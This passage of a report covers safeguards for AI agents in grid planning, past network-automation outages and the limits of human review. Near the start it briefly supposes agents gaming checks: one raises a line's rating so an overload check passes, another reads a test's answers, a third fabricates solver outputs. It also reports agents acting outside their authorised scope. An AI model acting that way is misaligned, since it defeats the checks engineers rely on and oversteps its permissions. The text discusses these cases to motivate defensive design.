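Rojas and colleagues distinguish *read tools*, which retrieve or calculate information, from *write tools*, which change something, such as a schedule or a control setting. A planning study rarely needs write access to a live system. The agent can work on a copy of the grid model, and an engineer can delete the copy if the agent damages it.

*Typed commands* limit what the agent can do to the copy. AgentiGrid accepts only 16 kinds of command, such as setting the demand at a bus or taking a line out of service, rather than letting the agent edit the file freely. Conventional software checks whether each command makes sense for the grid, rejects those that don't, and applies the rest to a fresh copy.

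This protection depends on which commands are on the list. AgentiGrid's list includes commands that change a line's rating and the permitted voltages, and the software then checks for violations against the changed limits. An agent asked to remove an overload on a 250 MW line could raise the rating to 300 MW, and the check would pass. Some studies do need to vary these limits, for example to test a proposed upgrade. For other studies, the designers could leave those commands out or also check against the original limits.

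Picault and Goubet would also match the tools to the person using the agent. Planners need tools that alter the network's structure, but grid operations staff would not get them. An expert would approve the plan before the agent starts and review the results at each new stage. RTE's component can export a study as a script, so another engineer can rerun it without the language model.

The software itself has to enforce these limits. GridMind's instructions tell the language model never to fabricate solver outputs, but instructions alone can't prevent it from doing so. Trashchenkov likewise argues that telling an agent not to read a test's answers is no safeguard if it can open the file. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that some of their agents had acted outside their authorised scope.

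When an agent prepares a change to a live system, it can submit an exact list of the proposed edits along with the test results. An engineer approves or rejects the list, and conventional software applies it if approved, so the agent cannot alter it. This review gives up some of the agent's speed advantage, and an engineer who approves dozens of lists a day may stop reading them closely, a form of automation bias.

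Read-only access is still risky because grid models and operating data are often confidential. A utility that can't send them to an outside company can download an open-weight AI model and run it on its own computers. It would need to test that AI model separately, since results from a larger commercial one may not apply to it. In Trashchenkov's tests, a smaller open model scored below the strongest agents.

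## Automated network changes, their verification and their outages

Conventional software that changes live networks has a much longer record than language-model agents. Phone companies and cloud providers have used it for years on thousands of devices at a time, and they or their regulators have published detailed accounts of changes that went wrong.

### From typed commands to computed settings

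Network engineers used to log in to each router and type commands. If a change needs five lines on each of 200 routers, an engineer who gets one line in 1,000 wrong will make one mistake on average. Scripts replaced much of this typing by filling in a template with each router's name and addresses and sending out the results. This eliminates most typing errors, but a mistake in the template reaches all 200 routers within minutes.

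Routers traditionally compute their own routes from information that neighbouring routers send them. In *software-defined networking*, a central controller collects the state of every link, computes routes for the whole network and sends instructions to each device. The controller can spread traffic more evenly because it has data on the whole network, but a bug in it can affect every device.

Mobile networks have thousands of cells, and the best settings for each cell depend on its neighbours. Since 2008, industry standards have included functions for *self-organising networks*. For example, a base station can build its own list of neighbouring cells from phones' reports, or move users from a busy cell to a quiet one. Many of these functions follow fixed rules, though suppliers also sell versions that use trained models.

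Such functions can conflict even when each one works as designed. A phone might normally move from cell A to cell B when B's signal is stronger by 3 decibels (dB), and back when A's is stronger by 3 dB. If A is busy, load-balancing software can lower its margin to −4 dB, so that phones leave even when B's signal is up to 4 dB weaker. A phone that receives A 3.5 dB more strongly than B will then move to B and immediately meet the condition for moving back. To prevent this, the two margins must add up to at least zero. Here they add up to −1 dB, and raising B's margin to 5 dB would solve the problem. The standards therefore let neighbouring base stations agree on both margins together.

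TM Forum, an industry association, grades network automation from level 0, where people do everything, to level 5, where software runs the network without them. At level 2, software does some tasks by following rules engineers set in advance. At level 4, it predicts problems and makes most decisions, while people mainly set goals. An operator may be at level 4 for repairing faults in its radio equipment and level 1 for changing its core routers. The level measures how much people still do and is only weak evidence of how reliable the software is.

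### Searching for a packet that breaks a rule

Engineers can test a change by sending a few packets of data through the network. But the header fields that routers commonly check (addresses, ports and protocol) contain 104 bits, which allows about 2 × 10³¹ combinations, too many to test one by one. *Configuration verification* checks whole groups of headers at once. The verifier models how each device would forward packets and calculates whether any packet could break a stated rule. If one could, the verifier returns that packet as a counterexample.

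Researchers introduced *header space analysis*, one of the origins of this method, in 2012. It treats a packet header of L bits as a point in an L-dimensional space, and turns questions about which devices can reach which others into algebra on regions of that space (*VERCEL*, 2024). A region can be written as a pattern of 0s, 1s and x's, where x stands for either value.

In a simplified example, a phone company's network uses four-bit addresses, and its emergency-call server is at 1010. The company wants to block traffic to two retired test servers, at 1000 and 1001. The pattern 100x, where x can be 0 or 1, covers exactly those two addresses. By mistake, the new filter blocks 10xx, which covers four addresses, including the emergency-call server's.

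The company requires every phone to be able to reach the emergency server. The verifier compares the filter with the server's address, 1010, bit by bit. The intended pattern, 100x, has a 0 in third place where the address has a 1, so it would not block emergency calls. The mistaken pattern, 10xx, matches the address in all four places, so the verifier returns a packet sent to that address as a counterexample. An engineer who tested only the retired servers would have found them blocked, as intended, and might have approved the change.

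Suppose emergency calls normally reach the server through router A but can also go through router B. Only B has the new filter.

| Filter on router B | Addresses blocked | Emergency calls, all links working | Emergency calls, A's link down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100x | 1000, 1001 | Connected | Connected |
| 10xx | 1000, 1001, 1010, 1011 | Connected | Blocked |

A check of how the network forwards calls today would find nothing wrong, because no emergency call passes through B. To find the fault, the verifier has to work out from the configurations what the routers would do if A's link failed. *Plankton* (2019) describes how researchers moved from checking the current forwarding state to analysing configurations. Some of the newer tools also accept assumptions about conditions such as the maximum number of failures or the routes that other companies advertise. Planners who apply the N-1 criterion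 to a power grid also test for failures, because a fault may not show while the grid is operating normally.

Batfish, an early tool for analysing network configurations, reads routers' settings, simulates how the routers would exchange routes, and checks the resulting forwarding behaviour. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis* (Fogel, Fung and colleagues, 2015) reports a test on two large university networks. Batfish found many violations of each of three rules, and the operators confirmed that most were errors and fixed several within a day. The remaining violations show that a network can break a general rule on purpose, so someone who knows the network has to review the results.

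The Batfish prototype was too slow and inflexible for large companies. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) describes how the developers made it about a thousand times faster, partly by using *binary decision diagrams*, a compact way to store large sets of headers. Batfish, which contains no trained model, can now analyse networks with thousands of devices within minutes. By 2024 its developers counted more than 50 companies using it, and Oracle had built a path-checking tool for its cloud on it.

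A verifier can still miss a bad change. The rule it breaks may not be written down, or the model may not match how a particular manufacturer's router behaves. The snapshot of the network can be out of date by the time the check finishes, especially when updates arrive in bursts. A model of where packets go also usually leaves out whether a router has enough memory and processing power.

The published accounts of four large outages describe failures of ordinary automation and procedure. None mentions a trained model or a language-model agent.

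### Facebook, October 2021

Facebook's engineers regularly take parts of its *backbone*, the private network between its data centres, offline for maintenance. On 4 October 2021, during one of these jobs, a command meant to assess the backbone's capacity disconnected the entire backbone. Facebook (2021) explains that its systems audit such commands, but a bug in the audit tool kept it from stopping this one. The company never published the command or the bug, and told Communications of the ACM it had nothing to add. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an independent verifier would have stopped the command.

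The failure then spread to the *domain name system* (DNS), which translates names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. Facebook's DNS servers stop advertising themselves to the internet when they can't reach its data centres. This helps when one location loses its connection, because users can go to another. This time every location had lost its connection, so all the DNS servers stopped advertising themselves, and the rest of the internet could no longer find Facebook even though the servers still worked.

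Facebook's engineers couldn't reach the equipment remotely because both the normal and the backup access were down. Many of their diagnostic tools also depended on DNS. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down. Engineers then had to restore service gradually, because power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts and a sudden return could have damaged electrical systems. Facebook had practised for the loss of a whole region, which helped, but never for the loss of the entire backbone.

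The outage lasted more than five hours, according to the trade outlet Data Center Frontier. Facebook promised stronger testing and said it would look for ways to simulate the loss of its backbone. It did not promise to make its routers easier to access, because it considered better everyday security worth a slower recovery from a rare event.

### Rogers, July 2022

On 8 July 2022, the Canadian operator Rogers was in the sixth of seven phases of upgrading its core network, which carried both mobile and fixed-line traffic. At 4:43 a.m., its staff deleted a filter from the routers that feed traffic into the core, to tidy up the routers' configuration. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent report for the Canadian regulator, explains that the filter had kept the internet's full list of routes out of the protocol Rogers used internally.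 Without the filter, the routers flooded the core with routing data. The core began to fail within two minutes, and more than 12 million customers lost service. Rogers restored service gradually until about 7 a.m. the next day.

Rogers had originally rated the upgrade as high-risk. By the sixth phase, its risk-assessment algorithm had lowered the rating to "Low" because earlier changes had succeeded, so the change needed no laboratory test or senior approval. Lowering the rating for this reason was a mistake, because the earlier changes were different from this one.

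The core routers also had no limit on how much routing data they accepted. A verifier that checked only where packets would go might have passed the change, since the routes in the flood were real. A rule that capped the number of routes in the internal protocol could have caught it.

The network that Rogers used to manage its equipment depended on the failed core, so engineers had to travel to the routers. Many of them could not phone each other, because they were Rogers customers too. Nearly five hours after the outage began, Rogers started sending SIM cards from other operators to its remote sites. Staff had made several changes that night and did not know which one to undo. They concentrated on the core routers at first, and took about 14 hours to trace the fault to the other routers.

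Rogers' radio masts kept working without the core, so many phones stayed connected to them and did not try another company's network for emergency calls. Rogers took nearly four hours to warn the companies that route such calls.

Rogers has since limited the routing data its routers accept, built a separate management network and bought backup connections from other companies. It also replaced the risk algorithm with one that would have rated the 2022 change as high-risk. A separate core for mobile traffic, at a planned cost of C$261 million, was still unfinished when Xona Partners wrote its report. The Canadian regulator, the CRTC (2024), concluded that the measures had addressed the cause of the outage. It is less clear whether Rogers has introduced automatic rollback. Xona Partners describes it as in place on the core routers in one passage but lists it as under investigation in another.

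### AT&T Mobility, February 2024

On 22 February 2024, a safeguard meant to stop faults from spreading through AT&T Mobility's network disconnected its customers. At 2:42 a.m., an employee added a piece of equipment with the wrong settings during routine maintenance. Three minutes later, AT&T's voice and 5G data services failed across the United States, according to the FCC's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings*.

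AT&T's procedures required a colleague to review the settings, but nobody did. One employee made the error, another loaded the change, and no control blocked unreviewed changes. Laboratory testing had not revealed the problem. The next device in the network lacked a control that would have contained the error, so it passed it on. The network then entered "protect mode", which disconnected every device to keep the fault from reaching other systems.

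The outage affected more than 125 million registered devices and blocked over 92 million calls, including more than 25,000 to emergency services. Phones that had lost their normal service could still make emergency calls through another company's masts, but not through AT&T's.

AT&T removed the faulty equipment in about two hours. Then all the phones tried to register at once and overwhelmed the registration systems. Registering 125 million phones at 5,000 a second would take about seven hours, even if no attempt failed. AT&T restored service for emergency workers by 5 a.m., but registrations did not return to normal until 12:30 p.m., and some calls failed for several more hours.

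Within 48 hours, AT&T had searched its network for other devices that lacked the same control and added it to them. It also changed its procedures so that maintenance can't go ahead until the required reviews are confirmed. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers* (2024) listed practices that could have prevented or reduced the outage, such as testing a change in a realistic laboratory and preparing a plan to undo it. The industry had recommended all of these practices for almost a decade or more.

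### AWS, October 2025

AWS traces its outage to a hidden defect in its automation, not to a change by an engineer. The software managed DNS records for DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services rely on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two components. The DNS Planner monitors the machines that distribute traffic and regularly produces a new plan listing the machines to use and each one's share of traffic. Three independent copies of the DNS Enactor then apply the plans. AWS doesn't describe either component as a trained model.

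With invented plan numbers, the failure on 19 October went like this:

1. One Enactor picks up plan 100, confirms that it is newer than the plan in use, and starts to apply it. It runs into unusual delays.
2. The Planner produces plans 101 to 120.
3. Another Enactor applies plan 120 everywhere and starts to delete plans that are much older.
4. The delayed Enactor reaches DynamoDB's main address and replaces plan 120 with plan 100, relying on the check it made at the start.
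5. The clean-up deletes plan 100 because it is 20 versions old, although it is now in use.

DynamoDB's main address no longer pointed to any machines, so new connections failed. The deletion also prevented every Enactor from applying another plan, and engineers had to repair the system by hand. Every plan could have passed a check of its contents, because the fault was in the order in which the Enactors applied the plans. If the Enactor had compared version numbers in the same step as each replacement, it would have rejected plan 100.

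Engineers found the DNS problem in 50 minutes and restored the records in just over two and a half hours. By then the failure had spread to EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers. The software that manages EC2's physical servers has to renew a lease on each one, and many leases had expired. When it tried to renew them all, the renewals took so long that they timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system.

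A backlog of network settings then delayed connections for new virtual computers. AWS's load balancers distribute traffic among machines and rely on health checks. These checks failed for some machines that were working normally, and the software took them out of service. Engineers turned off some of this automation at 9:36 a.m. The disruption ended at 2:20 p.m., more than 14 hours after it began.

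AWS switched off the Planner and Enactor worldwide until it could fix the defect and add protection against incorrect plans. It is also adding "velocity control", which limits how much capacity a single load balancer can remove during this kind of failure, and building tests of the EC2 recovery process that broke down.

### Limits on what one change can affect

The Rogers and AT&T reports provide the best evidence for limits on the equipment that receives a change. Xona Partners found that an overload limit on Rogers' core routers could have prevented its failure, and the FCC concluded that proper controls on the next device would have prevented AT&T's. Such limits are useful because they don't depend on anyone preventing or predicting the original mistake.

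Automatic protection also needs limits. Facebook's DNS servers, AT&T's protect mode and AWS's health checks all removed equipment or customers to contain a fault, and all made the outage worse for users. Suppose a service has 100 machines and needs 70 to carry its traffic. If software can remove at most 20 without a person's approval, at least 80 will stay in service during false alarms. But if 40 machines are actually broken, 20 of them will stay in service, and roughly one request in four will fail until someone intervenes. The right limit depends on whether false alarms or simultaneous breakdowns are more likely, and on how quickly a person can respond.

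### Staged release

In a *staged release*, an operator applies a change to a small part of the network and checks the results before extending it. Rogers's seven phases contained different changes, so success in the first five was little evidence that the sixth would work. A staged release would have removed the filter from one router first, ideally one whose failure couldn't affect the rest.

Small trials are likely to miss rare faults. If a change breaks one router in 1,000, a trial on 100 routers has about a 90% chance of missing the fault. A longer trial may catch a fault that takes time to develop, but the AWS defect required an unlikely coincidence of delays, which might not have occurred in months of testing.

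The parts of the network also have to be able to fail separately. AT&T's change involved only one piece of equipment, the smallest possible first stage, but it still took down its network nationwide. AWS runs its services in separate regions, which kept most of the damage in northern Virginia. But a defect in Redshift, a data-analysis service, made some logins in every region depend on Virginia, so some customers elsewhere also lost access.

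### Automatic rollback

Operators can set a router to restore its previous settings unless an engineer confirms the new ones within, say, ten minutes. The timer runs on the router itself, so it works even if the change cuts off the engineer's access. Rogers had not set this up in 2022, though Xona Partners found it unclear whether the timer would have helped with the routers that had lost the filter.

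Rollback is easier if engineers make one change at a time. If they make three in a night and a fault appears, there are seven possible causes: any one of the changes, any pair or all three. Operators also have to protect the earlier version from deletion and make sure that its settings still suit the current network. AWS's delayed Enactor effectively performed an unwanted rollback when it replaced a new plan with an old one.

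Restoring the settings doesn't necessarily restore the service, as AT&T's ten hours of further problems show. Operators also need a way to bring customers back gradually. Rogers did this well in 2022. It had learned from an outage in April 2021 to limit the rate at which phones could reconnect, and it did so from the start.

### Management access that survives an outage

Engineers can repair a network remotely only if they can still reach it. At Rogers, the management network failed along with the core network that engineers needed to repair. Facebook's backup access also failed, although the company doesn't explain why. To stay reachable during an outage, a management network needs its own links and can't depend on the main network for services such as DNS or logins.

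The simplest test of backup access is to disconnect a site from the main network and see whether engineers can still log in and contact each other. Rogers had run emergency drills before 2022, but they did not reveal the missing backup connections. Backup access also gives attackers another target, so operators have to secure it without making it depend on the systems engineers would use it to repair.

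### Which safeguards suit construction plans

AT&T's requirement for a confirmed review can be applied directly to planning. A grid operator's software could block publication of a connection study until a named engineer has recorded a check of the study's input data.

Limits on sudden changes would also work for planning software. A grid operator could hold any cost share that moves by more than 20% between two versions of a study until someone explains the change. If an entry disappeared from the list of failures, one plant's share could rise by half, as in the earlier three-bus example, and the operator would investigate. The limit wouldn't catch an error already in the previous study, because the error wouldn't change the share between versions.

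Builders can sometimes stage construction. In the three-bus grid, a planner who is unsure whether demand will reach 350 or 400 MW could build the second line between buses 1 and 3 first and add another only if demand grows, without wasting any of the first investment. Each stage has to be a complete project, because a partly built line is useless. The effects of a router change appear within minutes, but a new power line can take a decade to plan and build, so the additional line may arrive years after customers need it.

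A plan can be rolled back only before construction starts, when a regulator can still withdraw it and engineers can return to an earlier version of the grid model. Once construction starts, a utility may be able to move a transformer to another site, but it can't recover the cost of digging a trench. Construction plans therefore need more checking before approval than a network change that an operator can undo in ten minutes.

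The equipment in a plan needs management access. A utility that controls a substation through a mobile mast powered by that substation could lose remote control during a long failure, as in the earlier storm example. A planner can check for such circular dependencies by removing the substation from the grid model, then removing every mast that would lose power, and testing whether the utility could still reach the substation's controls. If it couldn't, the plan should include a second link with a separate power source.

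## What human reviewers can catch

A reviewer can still miss a wrong setting under a rule like AT&T's, which requires a confirmed review before maintenance. Reviewers' ability to catch such errors matters more as software drafts more of the plans and engineers spend more time reading its output.

### Approval, supervision and audit

Under *approval of each decision*, a person must agree before a decision takes effect. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes a trained model that suggests actions to a grid operator and shows their likely effects. The operator confirms an action before anything changes on the live grid. Under *supervision*, the software acts by itself and a person can stop it, as AWS's engineers did when they turned off some of their automation during the 2025 outage. In a *later audit*, someone examines decisions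 that have already taken effect.

| What the person needs | Approval of each decision | Supervision | Later audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough for every decision, even on a busy day | Enough between the first sign of trouble and the harm | Enough to finish before the decision becomes irreversible |
| Information | The inputs, the result and the options the software rejected | Measurements and alarms that work even if the software fails | Stored inputs, software version and output |
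| Competence | Can judge a proposal without the tool's help | Can recognise trouble and take over | Can redo the work |
| Authority | To refuse | To stop the software without asking first | To reopen a decision |
| Workable alternative | Another plan, or staff who can make one | Manual control or simpler automation | A new study, a corrected bill or a refund |

Reviewers need expertise, time, an alternative plan and the authority to refuse, and if one of these is missing, the others may be of little use. An engineer might recognise that a proposed upgrade is unrealistic, but if the results are due tomorrow and nobody on her team can work out another upgrade, she will probably approve it. Some laws require human oversight, but a legal right to refuse doesn't give her more time or an alternative plan.

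The 2023 assistant produces its suggestions in under three seconds, which its developers say lets operators consider them without losing time, but judging the suggestions still takes operators as long as it did before. For *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) held two sessions in the control room of TenneT, the Dutch and German transmission operator, in which operators thought aloud while they worked. The operators had time to compare plans a day ahead, when forecasts were uncertain, but little time closer to real time, when forecasts were better. For a sudden outage, Koster and colleagues propose a design in which the operator limits the software to one region and less than five minutes of computing, then picks a plan from the results.

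Planning engineers usually have weeks to review a decision, so they can realistically approve each one before it takes effect. Auditing afterward suits decisions that are easy to reverse, such as the Wi-Fi permissions that automated frequency coordination (AFC) systems renew daily. If an auditor finds a mistake in the case for a transmission line that has already been built, the finding can only improve plans for later lines.

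### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario lost power. The trouble began in the area served by FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. Its operators had the authority to disconnect some customers to save the rest of the grid, and about an hour to do it, but they didn't know anything was wrong.

The joint US–Canadian task force that investigated the 2003 Northeast blackout found that FirstEnergy's alarm program had stopped working at 2:14 p.m. Nothing told the operators that it had failed, so they didn't know they were missing alarms. At 2:32, a neighbouring utility phoned about a line that had briefly tripped, but the operators had seen no alarm for it and discounted the report. Three major lines then sagged into overgrown trees and disconnected, at 3:05, 3:32 and 3:41. The company's computer staff knew that servers had failed and restarted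 them, but did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working again.

MISO, which was responsible for monitoring the wider region, also had a faulty picture of the grid. It relied on a *state estimator*, a program that works out the condition of the whole grid from scattered measurements. Around midday the program stopped giving usable results because it had the wrong status for a line that had gone out of service. An analyst corrected the status but forgot to turn the program's automatic runs back on. When staff noticed, the wrong status for a second line made the results unusable again. The program returned to normal at 4:04 p.m., about two minutes before another major line disconnected and the failure began to spread far beyond Ohio.

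The task force estimated that disconnecting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that last line failed could have prevented the wider blackout. More suspicious operators might have worked out the problem from the phone calls, but the grid looked normal on their own screens. Supervision failed because the operators depended on the programs that had broken down.

Neither program was a trained model, but the same remedy applies to any type of software. A separate program can send a test alarm every minute and alert the operators if one fails to arrive. Planners could similarly put a known overload into a copy of each study. If the overload is missing from the results, some step between the input file and the report has failed.

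### Grid operators working with recommendation tools

Even when the information is sound, people can accept a bad recommendation or reject a good one. Researchers have rarely observed grid operators doing either, and the existing studies are very small.

*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) reports a pilot with a single participant at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. The pilot used ACAT, a tool with a neural network that helped recommend ways of keeping a 118-bus grid within its limits after a failure. After a training session, the participant worked through seven scenarios in a replica control room, each with and without the tool.

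The operator took longer with ACAT in four of the seven scenarios, and almost twice as long in one of them. The difference could easily have been due to chance, and in one of the faster runs he remembered the solution from before. In five scenarios he trusted ACAT less than his operating manual on every measure, giving it averages of 1.7 to 2.3 out of 5, compared with 3.0 to 3.3 for the manual. One reason was that ACAT often recommended cutting off customers, which operators treat as a last resort, and he solved every scenario without doing so. Another was that ACAT identified places by bus number, whereas operators know substations by name, so he had to translate each recommendation before he could judge it.

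His distrust may sometimes have been excessive. In one scenario he needed much smaller changes to the grid with ACAT than without it, although having already solved that scenario once would also have helped. In another, he tested a plan in the simulator and it removed every violation, but he left out one step when he applied it because he was confident that fewer actions would do. The grid ended up outside its limits. Rerunning the calculation on the changed plan would have exposed the problem, so a person's edits need the same check as the software's proposal.

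A study with one participant can't show how operators in general behave. The larger European study involved eight people, all the senior operators using TenneT's GridOptions. This tool looks for ways to relieve overloaded lines over the next 24 hours. It is optimisation software, though its developers call it AI-based. It presents several plans with their effects instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject.

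In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) took each of eight operators through 11 small tasks in the control room. All eight finished, four without difficulty, and the group scored 90 out of 100. Their trust was moderate, at 69. Three operators, two of them chosen because they had done so well, also rated usability at 92 and workload at zero.

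These results show that operators can use GridOptions easily, but not that they would catch its mistakes, because Viebahn and colleagues never gave them a poor suggestion. The researchers acknowledge this and add that a stressful day might produce different results. In the recordings, operators sometimes skipped the last step, a look at the substation drawing with the exact switching actions, because they already knew the actions. Skipping it saves time when the plan is right, but if the software had proposed a slightly different action from the usual one, the operator would have seen the difference in the drawing. A follow-up study could examine these skipped checks.

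AI4REALNET, a research project funded by the European Union, may eventually supply better evidence. According to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, by September 2025 the project had prepared 12 test scenarios and 62 measures for power grids, railways and air traffic, along with ways to assess operators' trust and workload. The report describes the tests but contains no results from operators.

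### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it enough. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of mistake, according to *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software. People make an *omission error* when they miss a problem because the software did not report it, and a *commission error* when they follow its incorrect advice. FirstEnergy's operators made something like an omission error when they discounted the phone call.

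Medicine has the clearest measurements. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, correct suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
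|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when they were given a wrong suggestion. The researchers invented the suggestions and made 30% of the later ones wrong, so the figures don't predict error rates in a hospital, let alone in a planning office.

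Reviewers also make omission errors. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* cites a mammogram study in which doctors failed to act on abnormalities that the computer had not marked. When an image was ambiguous, some took the absence of a mark as reassurance.

Some evidence also suggests that automation bias is weaker in people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of those nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, and asked them to judge unfamiliar matters, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks that matched their work. Unrepresentative participants are a common problem in this research. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reports that 20 of 22 studies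 of people's reliance on AI used lay people or online workers, and that about a third used a simulated AI.

It is reasonable to assume that automation bias affects grid engineers, although we can't estimate the size of the effect from these studies. Engineers should do better than online workers because they are experts with a professional interest in getting the answer right, but the radiologists were experts too. The 2025 survey also suggests that bias increases when people have to make predictions, because prediction is harder, and much of grid planning is prediction. An engineer can immediately see that a bus number is wrong, but she has little to check a program's estimate of demand in 2038 against.

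Language-model agents may make automation bias worse, because they explain wrong answers as fluently as right ones. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that people put less effort into thinking of other interpretations when they are given a coherent recommendation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which doctors showed automation bias when a language model was wrong. However, the review in *Augmentation or erosion* found no study that directly tested whether fluent language itself increases the bias.

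### Reviewing 80,000 application items

Suppose a grid operator receives applications containing 80,000 items, such as equipment ratings, diagrams and proofs of land rights, and 2% of the items are defective. A document-review tool similar to PJM's HyperQ catches 95% of the defective items and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. These figures are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
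| Defective | 1,520 | 80 | 1,600 |
| Sound | 3,920 | 74,480 | 78,400 |
| Total | 5,440 | 74,560 | 80,000 |

Only 1,520 of the 5,440 items flagged by a tool that is right 95% of the time are defective, or 28%. Sound items are so much more common than defective ones that the small share the tool wrongly flags outnumbers the defective items it catches. At five minutes per flag, the reviewers need about 450 hours, or 11 weeks of one engineer's time. Reading all 80,000 items at the same speed would take one engineer more than three years.

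After a few hundred false alarms, a reviewer may start to dismiss flags too quickly. If reviewers wrongly dismiss 10% of the real defects the tool flags, another 152 get through on top of the 80 the tool missed, for a total of 232. This may still be better than a review without the tool. Engineers who read everything and caught 80% of the defects would miss 320, after far more work.

The reviewers will not see the 80 defects that the tool did not flag unless they also check items it passed. A random check of 1,000 such items finds about one defect on average, and there is roughly a one-in-three chance that it finds none. Finding no defects in the sample would show only, with 95% confidence, that there were fewer than about 220 among all the items the tool passed.

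Checking 2,800 items would give reviewers a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 80 defects, but it would take about 230 hours. They can do better if they have an idea where the tool is weak. Suppose all 80 defects are in 2,000 items from projects that combine solar panels with batteries, because the tool handles their diagrams badly. Reviewers who checked 100 of those items would find about four defects. Reviewers should take extra samples from unusual or new types of project, but they still need a random sample of everything else in case the weakness is somewhere they did not expect.

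The same table can describe an interconnection study if possible failures replace the application items. But as with SUGAR's 99.2% match, one missed overload can matter more than all the others, so engineers would need to know which overloads the software missed.

### Skill loss, and the case for freeing engineers

Engineers can't redo a doubtful study unless they know how to do that kind of study. CIGRE, an international association of power-system engineers, set up a working group on AI in grid operation partly because of concerns like this. CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* summarises the group's work, which ended in 2024, and warns that less human oversight can leave people with a poorer understanding of how AI-driven decisions affect the grid.

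The warning is plausible, but CIGRE bases it on concerns about financial markets, not on measurements in control rooms. CIGRE surveyed 109 people in 26 countries, 58 of them from system operators, about where they used or were considering AI and what stood in the way. The survey did not measure whether anyone's skills had declined. CIGRE also sees benefits in AI, because operators already face too much data and too many manual processes.

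Hitachi, which sells software to grid planners, argues more strongly for automation. It says that engineers spend too much time correcting applications, converting models between formats and handing over files, and too little on engineering judgment. Hitachi has a commercial interest in this claim, but Rojas and colleagues also found that preparing and interpreting studies takes up most of an expert's time. An engineer who no longer has to retype line data could use that time to check whether a proposed upgrade can fit in the substation.

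Both arguments can be right, because a study consists of many tasks and engineers learn different things from them. An engineer probably learns little about the grid from converting a file between formats, but she learns a lot from deciding how much each power station should produce in a summer case, or from finding out why a calculation will not converge. Even dull data work has some value if it helps her learn what a normal line rating looks like, because an automatic check of the input file misses a rating that is wrong but plausible.

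The engineers who review automated studies today mostly learned by doing such studies themselves, but their successors may not have that chance. This is a reason to worry because, in the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. The experiment doesn't show which part of their experience helped, so people designing a training programme would have to guess what to preserve.

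If managers use the time saved to assign engineers more studies, the engineers have no more time for judgment than before and get less practice.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, by Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, argues that designers can build tools that help operators learn. It says operators need to understand the grid, the software's limits, their own strengths and weaknesses, and how their decisions affect their colleagues' decisions. Software could help operators understand their strengths and weaknesses by showing them patterns in their choices, such as nearly always taking the first plan on the list. This proposal comes from the AI4REALNET project, and its effect on skill is still unproven.

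### Comparing the remedies

In a *blind parallel study*, a second engineer does the work without seeing the software's answer. Some experimental evidence supports forming a view first. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment with trainee teachers. Their work is very different from grid planning, but the mechanism should carry over, because someone who has already reached an answer can compare the advice with it.

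In a full parallel study, the two engineers should use separate data sources where possible. Such a study is expensive, so a grid operator would probably reserve it for costly upgrades and a random selection of ordinary ones. A cheaper check is for the reviewer to write down a rough expectation before she opens the report. In the three-bus grid, she might expect a limit of 250 MW under the N-1 criterion. If the agent had loaded the planned second line and reported 375 MW, she would immediately have reason to check the input file.

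*Seeded errors* measure how well reviewers find mistakes. A colleague plants known errors in copies of some studies and counts how many the reviewers catch. Suppose he plants 20, and the reviewers find 15 of them along with 30 real errors. They have caught 75% of the planted errors, so there were probably about 40 real ones, of which about ten remain. With only 20 planted errors, the catch rate is uncertain, and the number remaining could be anywhere from about 3 to 29. The estimate also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. If he plants mostly typing mistakes, he will learn little about whether reviewers notice a failure that a study left out. He also has to keep the altered copies out of the published results.

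Explanations are easier to add, but their effect varies more. GridOptions shows the case for and against several plans, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues say reduces both excessive and insufficient reliance on the software. The design is sensible, but the TenneT study didn't test bad suggestions, so it could not confirm this benefit. Showing several plans also doesn't protect an operator from a mistake common to all of them. If the grid model overstates a line's limit, all the plans may use that line too heavily.

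An explanation helps most when the reviewer can check it. "This upgrade improves reliability" gives her nothing to test. If the software reports that losing line 2–3 would load line 1–3 to 120% of its limit, she can run that case in another program. She should still ask which failures the software left out, because the explanation usually doesn't cover them.

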